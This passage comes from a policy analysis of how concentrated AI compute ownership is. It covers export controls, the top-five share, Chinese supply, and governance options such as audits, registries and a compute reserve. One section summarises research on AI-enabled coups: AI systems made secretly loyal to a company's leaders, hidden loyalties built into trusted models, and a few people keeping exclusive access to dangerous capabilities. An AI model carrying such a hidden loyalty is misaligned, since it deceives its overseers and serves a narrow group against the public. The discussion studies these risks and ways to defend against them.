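| 30% | 67% | 83% |
| **Actual share, with controls** | **71%** | **75%** |

The 60 percent row is the most plausible. It implies that the controls raised the top-five share worldwide but slightly lowered it outside China, because many of the displaced chips went to neoclouds and other buyers without custom chips. If Nvidia sent scarce chips to neoclouds to reduce its dependence on the hyperscalers, the share outside China fell further.

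Twenty percent is also a high estimate for China. With 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's sales, China would have received 2.0 to 2.7 million H100e. It got about 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips anyway, including smuggled ones, so the controls moved roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e to other buyers. If the top five bought 60 percent of that, they gained 0.5 to 0.9 million H100e, or three to five points of world share. Without the controls, they would have had 66 to 68 percent.

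### Custom chips, money, customers and power

Custom chips explain more of the top-five share than the controls do. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips totaled about 4.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Excluding them lowers the top five's share by about nine points, from 71 percent to 62 percent (9.5 million of the remaining 15.3 million H100e). Google sold few or no TPUs to other companies before 2026, so the controls didn't redirect those chips from China.

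Differences in spending best explain the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share of Nvidia's data center sales rose from about 53 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in 2025. Buyers in Europe and Japan could order the same chips without a license, but none of them increased its spending by tens of billions of dollars in a year. Demand from cloud customers also matters, most of all for Oracle, which bought chips because OpenAI had agreed to rent them.

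Access to electricity explains the location of AI chips better than it explains their ownership. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy calculate that moderate tariffs on servers would cost an American data center about a third as much as a one-year delay. Fast construction therefore gives the United States a large advantage as a location. But CoreWeave and xAI also build there, so fast construction doesn't give the top five companies the same advantage over other American firms.

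### Did the share rise when the controls tightened?

Epoch AI's series starts too late to compare shares before and after the controls of October 2022 and November 2023. Its first figure, 63 percent, is for early 2024. The series starts then because Epoch AI has no data on TPUs before 2023, and totals based on less than a year of earlier sales are unstable.

The controls could still have affected the top five's eight-point rise to 71 percent if the chips China had bought earlier became a smaller part of the world total. The A800s and H800s that China bought before November 2023 came to about 150,000 H100e, or roughly 6 percent of the 2.5 million that designers had sold by early 2024. By the end of 2025, all of China's legal imports made up 2 percent of the world total. If the top five picked up 60 percent of that drop, it gave them two to three of their eight points. Smuggling cancels most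 of this effect, because it brought China's Nvidia chips back to almost 6 percent of the total.

The April 2025 control on the H20 is no better an explanation. China had bought 1.5 million H20s, but these are equivalent to only about 225,000 H100s, so stopping the sales barely changed shares measured in H100 equivalents. By contrast, Google's share of world compute rose by about five percentage points during 2025, mostly because of TPUs.

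The 2026 figures are also evidence against export controls being the main cause of the concentration. China received few advanced chips legally that year, yet the top-five share appears to have leveled off or fallen slightly. If the controls were driving the share up, it should have kept rising.

### Concentration inside China

The controls have probably made China's chip supply less concentrated so far. Nvidia supplied about 55 percent of the 2.0 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and Huawei about a third. The HHI of suppliers was about 4,200 if all imports are counted as Nvidia's. If Nvidia had sold China 15 to 20 percent of its chips and Chinese companies had bought half as many domestic ones as they did, Nvidia would have supplied more than 80 percent, and the HHI would have been between 6,900 and 7,500.

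This could reverse if imports stay low. China would then depend on Huawei for most new chips, and other cloud companies would have to buy from a supplier that also runs large data centers. Huawei made more than three-quarters of China's domestic compute, so the HHI for domestic chipmakers is at least 5,700.

There is much less evidence on Chinese owners, which publish too little for anyone to calculate an HHI. The US government's H200 approvals favored large platforms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can also sign the biggest leases abroad and place the biggest orders with Huawei.

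The November 2026 rule may reduce that advantage. Its threshold still lets a start-up rent a small cluster abroad, so the large platforms have the most to lose. If they lost compute abroad, smaller developers would benefit, unless the platforms replaced it by buying more of Huawei's limited output at home.

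## Weighing a few holders of compute against many

A government could reach most of the world's AI compute by regulating seven American companies. In 2026 the American government mostly asked the leading AI companies to supervise themselves. Whether compute should stay with a few companies depends partly on whether governments will do more than that. It also depends on whether accidents and misuse, which are easier to prevent when few companies have the compute, are a larger risk than abuse of power, which concentration makes easier.

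### Why a few holders might be easier to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people, for four reasons. Large AI data centers are hard to hide (detectability). Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it (excludability). Officials can count chips and look up their speeds (quantifiability). Only a few companies can make advanced chips (supply chain concentration).

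Algorithms are much harder to control, because others can easily copy a method once it is published. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Finished models are also hard to control, since running one copy takes little compute and thieves can steal a private model. Intervening is easier during training, when the developer needs thousands of chips.

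At that stage, officials could require cloud companies to report large training runs, direct chips toward defensive research, or cut off a developer that breaks safety rules. The paper's 19 authors, several of them from OpenAI, disagree about which of these powers governments should use.

Their argument makes a stronger case for having few chipmakers than for having few owners. Even if a thousand companies owned the world's AI chips, nearly all the chips would still pass through TSMC's packaging lines, where officials could register each one. A 90-day training run of 10^27 operations takes 320,000 H100e, so the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were enough for at most 62 owners to each do one. Seven American companies had that much, and probably a few Chinese ones did too. Supervising 62 companies would be harder than supervising ten, but banking regulators already supervise far more than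 that.

Having only a few holders matters more when the aim is an agreement to slow down. A company that pauses alone loses ground to those that don't, so each company wants to know that the others will pause too. That is easier to check with five developers than with fifty. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about states, citing earlier research that spreading compute to many countries could make it harder to coordinate its responsible use.

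### Why a few holders might be the danger

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Their scenario assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. According to their summary, even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and others who can refuse to cooperate, and AI that did these people's work would remove that check.

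Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that others trust. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in established democracies.

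Compute matters most for exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues examine concentration both between AI projects and within the leading ones. More compute for rivals would shrink a leading project's advantage, but it wouldn't stop that project's managers from keeping its best model from their own colleagues. In an interview excerpted in *News You Can Use* (2025), Davidson says one reason a tiny group could gain so much control is the cost of chips, which was then hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier system. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about a week.

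The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, worries about the power that controlling compute gives a company even without a coup or superhuman AI. Such a company can set the terms for start-ups that rent its compute, favor its own products and gain influence over governments that depend on it. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological ends, though they might in the future. Elon Musk claims the right to take back Anthropic's compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. This is close to the kind of use they described, because it would let a competitor judge Anthropic's conduct.

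More holders could also make some coups easier. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* considers what happens when other developers, and eventually open models, match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. A smaller group could then disrupt important digital infrastructure at the right moment, without overwhelming force. This danger comes mainly from the spread of models, which need far less compute to run than to train. Keeping compute concentrated would delay the danger but probably not prevent it.

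### Allied data centers and broad chip sales

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to build AI data centers together. They expect the states that host AI compute to influence who controls AI and what values it has. They also think serious accidents would be more likely if authoritarian governments led in AI, because those governments are more likely to hide failures. In their view, even the United States can't build enough alone, because power grids, permitting and local opposition increasingly limit construction. A coalition could combine its members' sites, electricity, capital and suppliers.

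This proposal would spread compute across countries more than across companies. If Finland approves data centers faster, Microsoft may well build the next one there, and American companies already own around 45 percent of the compute outside the United States and China. The proposal also assumes that democracies can control their own AI companies and leaders, which Davidson and colleagues doubt.

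Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks have argued for selling American chips widely. On this view, if developers around the world write software for Nvidia's chips, the revenue pays for American research and Huawei has fewer customers. Refusing to sell would push other countries to build a supply chain that Washington can't influence. Sastry and colleagues also list this among the risks of controlling compute, because their case for controlling it depends on a concentrated supply chain.

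Nvidia profits from this policy, but that doesn't make the argument for it wrong. The argument's main weakness is that a chip keeps working after the sale. Washington can threaten to withhold the next generation, but it can't easily take back the chips a buyer already has. China also limits its own imports, which leaves little room for dependence in the country where the policy's supporters most want it.

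### Where the arguments part

For accidents and misuse, one careless or malicious holder may be enough. If each holder has an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of holders. With five holders it is 4.9 percent, and with twenty it is 18 percent. This calculation assumes that a small holder is as dangerous as a large one, which is wrong for any disaster that only the most powerful models could cause.

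Seizing power is different because the holder has to overcome everyone else. A company with half of the world's compute might succeed, while one of twenty equal companies would face nineteen others with similar systems. Someone who thinks stolen or badly controlled models are the main threat should therefore prefer few holders, and someone who worries more that a company's leaders will seize power should prefer many.

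Having few holders of compute helps only if a government can make them obey rules and won't abuse that control itself. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the likely plotters, so giving a government command of the few companies could replace one danger with another. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over compute could entrench authoritarian regimes.

Finally, they disagree about whether spreading compute speeds up a race. TSMC's capacity is limited, so in the short run, sending more chips to new holders mostly means sending fewer to others. That would still bring followers closer to the leaders, and a leader with a small lead has less room to pause. But a large lead only makes it possible to slow down. Anthropic can't cancel most of its infrastructure deals, so slowing down would be expensive however large its lead.

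### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. Each company would set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and give the auditor's reports to a board committee (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time."

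Trump called the pact "morally binding," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It had no penalties and at first no deadlines. Those came on December 3, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls |
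| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

No date says when the auditors must finish their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They include the five developers that used the most compute at the end of 2025, so the accord covers about 38 percent of the compute then running. Its coverage of owners is weaker. Google, Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned 39 percent of the world's compute, but Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which didn't sign, owned another 39 percent. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to the accord, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). A cloud company that hasn't signed has made no promise about what its customers outside the accord do.

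The accord is good evidence that a few companies are easy to bring together. It was signed only about a week after the first conversation about it, between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, and Zuckerberg then circulated the draft. But when a government has to deal with so few companies, one executive can have a large part in writing the rules. This doesn't prove that the rules are bad, since many critics wanted outside audits, but it may help explain why there are no penalties.

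The promised controls are also aimed more at accidents than at abuse of power. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways." An auditor could do that job well without checking whether a model is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

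The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In 2026 the federal government was still relying mainly on companies' consent. It signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. In August it kept its framework for such reviews secret and said it would not require licenses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

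The events of 2026 so far support only half of the governability claim. An agreement was quick to reach because there were few developers, but no federal agency can punish a company for breaking it. The audits due to begin in 2027 will be a better test, especially if one finds a serious problem and the company has to choose between fixing it and releasing a model on time.

### The slowdown lawsuit

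In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, September 12. Their companies and Anthropic together used about a third of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They claim that the leaders' statements amount to an illegal agreement between competitors that lowers the value of subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described strong pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, but they object to what they call "collective restraint."

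The court will have to decide whether the companies made an agreement, since public support for an idea does not clearly amount to one. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for a waiver before starting safety work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

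The case shows a difficulty in the argument for having few developers. A pact between companies that control much of the frontier could slow AI down, which appeals to people worried about safety but could also hurt customers. A pact between minor developers would have little effect on safety or customers. The companies could avoid the problem if a law required all of them to slow down, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

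Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leader gains more than its rivals from a pause that preserves everyone's position. This is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it doesn't show that the pace of AI development is safe.

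### Checking the companies that already have compute

The table compares how much compute three kinds of check would have reached at the end of 2025, if every company had complied.

| Check | Compute reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the seven American owners with known totals | 15.7 million H100e | 78% of all chips sold |
| Audits of the five leading developers | 6.1 million H100e | 38% of running compute |
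| Checks on OpenAI and Anthropic as cloud customers | 2.9 million H100e | 18% of running compute |

Reporting covers the most compute and takes little effort, because each owner already knows what it has. Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international chip registry, which could record chips as they change hands and make smuggling easier to detect. The records from both would be valuable targets for spies, and competitors could learn from a leak how much compute a new model needed. Reports show who could train a dangerous model, but usually not whether anyone is training one.

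Customer checks would require a cloud company to identify anyone who rents a large amount of compute, and perhaps to ask for a safety audit first. The American rule of November 2026 already gives data centers abroad a reason to check whether their large customers are Chinese. But customer checks don't apply to Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI when they use their own companies' chips, and those three used 3.2 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100e.

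Cloud companies also earn money by approving customers. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators set the conditions and cloud companies enforce them. The threshold would need regular review. If compute per dollar keeps improving by 30 percent a year, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold halves in less than three years, and the checks would gradually cover ordinary businesses.

Of these checks, only audits could find a hidden loyalty, and Davidson and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. An auditor would need access to the model and its training records, and protection from being fired for an unwelcome result. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor.

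Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing frontier systems with several outside groups and having governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Both measures reduce exclusive access without building anything new. A rule that set aside 1 percent of the seven owners' compute for outside researchers would provide 157,000 H100e, about as much as all the government and university machines listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in March 2025 combined.

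The most drastic check in Sastry and colleagues' paper is a compute reserve, a public body that buys most or all new AI chips and controls how fast they reach the market. In one of their examples, the reserve fills half of six months' orders and holds back the rest for at least another six months. At Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, buying the half it holds back of the company's data center products would cost about $108 billion. If the chips lost value as fast as compute per dollar improves, they would lose around 12 percent, or $13 billion, in six months. The reserve would also give its operators power over the pace of the whole industry, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

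They also describe a way to divide such power. Chips could be designed to prevent a very large training run from starting until several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No company or official could then act alone, but anyone whose approval was required could block useful work. They call this proposal speculative, so it can't replace audits any time soon.

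### Adding new holders

New holders have to be very large to change the balance. The table compares several additions with the 53 million H100e that the world is on course to have by the end of 2026.

| Change | Compute | Share of the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's five planned AI gigafactories | 1.25 million H100e | 2.4% |
| One gigawatt each in France and Australia | 2.4 million H100e | 4.5% |
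| A public body large enough to hold 5 percent | 2.65 million H100e | 5% |
| China buying 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output | 3.3–4.4 million H100e | 6–8% |

The European and Australian shares are too high, because the world will have much more compute by the time those sites open. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves expect the French and Australian projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

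A public body with 5 percent of the world's AI compute would need about 2.2 gigawatts of power and, at recent prices, $100 billion. If it took its share proportionally from everyone else, the top five's share would fall from 71 to 67 percent and the HHI of owners would fall by about 100 points. The body would have to add more than 4 million H100e in 2027 just to keep its 5 percent. Public compute can support independent research and safety testing, but governments can't match the hyperscalers on anything like current public budgets.

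Allied governments can add compute more cheaply by approving private data centers faster. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model, India would rise from fifth place to second among locations if it cut a year from its construction times. But if American companies owned the new sites, India would gain legal power over them while the number of compute owners stayed the same.

Selling more chips to China would be the largest change in the table. It would reduce the American share and strengthen companies that don't need Washington's approval for everything they do, but it would also strengthen the developers least likely to join an American agreement to slow down. People who value a balance of power between states may accept that tradeoff, but those hoping for restraint led by the United States should oppose it.

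Antitrust action could add owners of compute by splitting up companies, without any new data centers. The current inquiries into Nvidia wouldn't do this, since they concern how it sells chips. Dividing Google's compute equally between two companies would lower the top-five share from 71 to 66 percent and the HHI by about 310 points. Dividing all five hyperscalers this way would lower the share to 48 percent. Such cases take years, however, and might not change concentration among users, since OpenAI could still rent from both halves of a divided Microsoft.

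Separating cloud businesses from AI laboratories would improve oversight more than splitting companies in half. Google DeepMind would rent its compute, as Anthropic does, and customer checks would apply to its 1.6 million H100e. An outside owner of the chips could see how much compute DeepMind was using and refuse to rent it more. But DeepMind would lose a parent company that can pay for years of research from advertising revenue, and would quickly need customers or investors. That could increase the commercial pressure that Amodei and Karpf both blame for making AI more dangerous.
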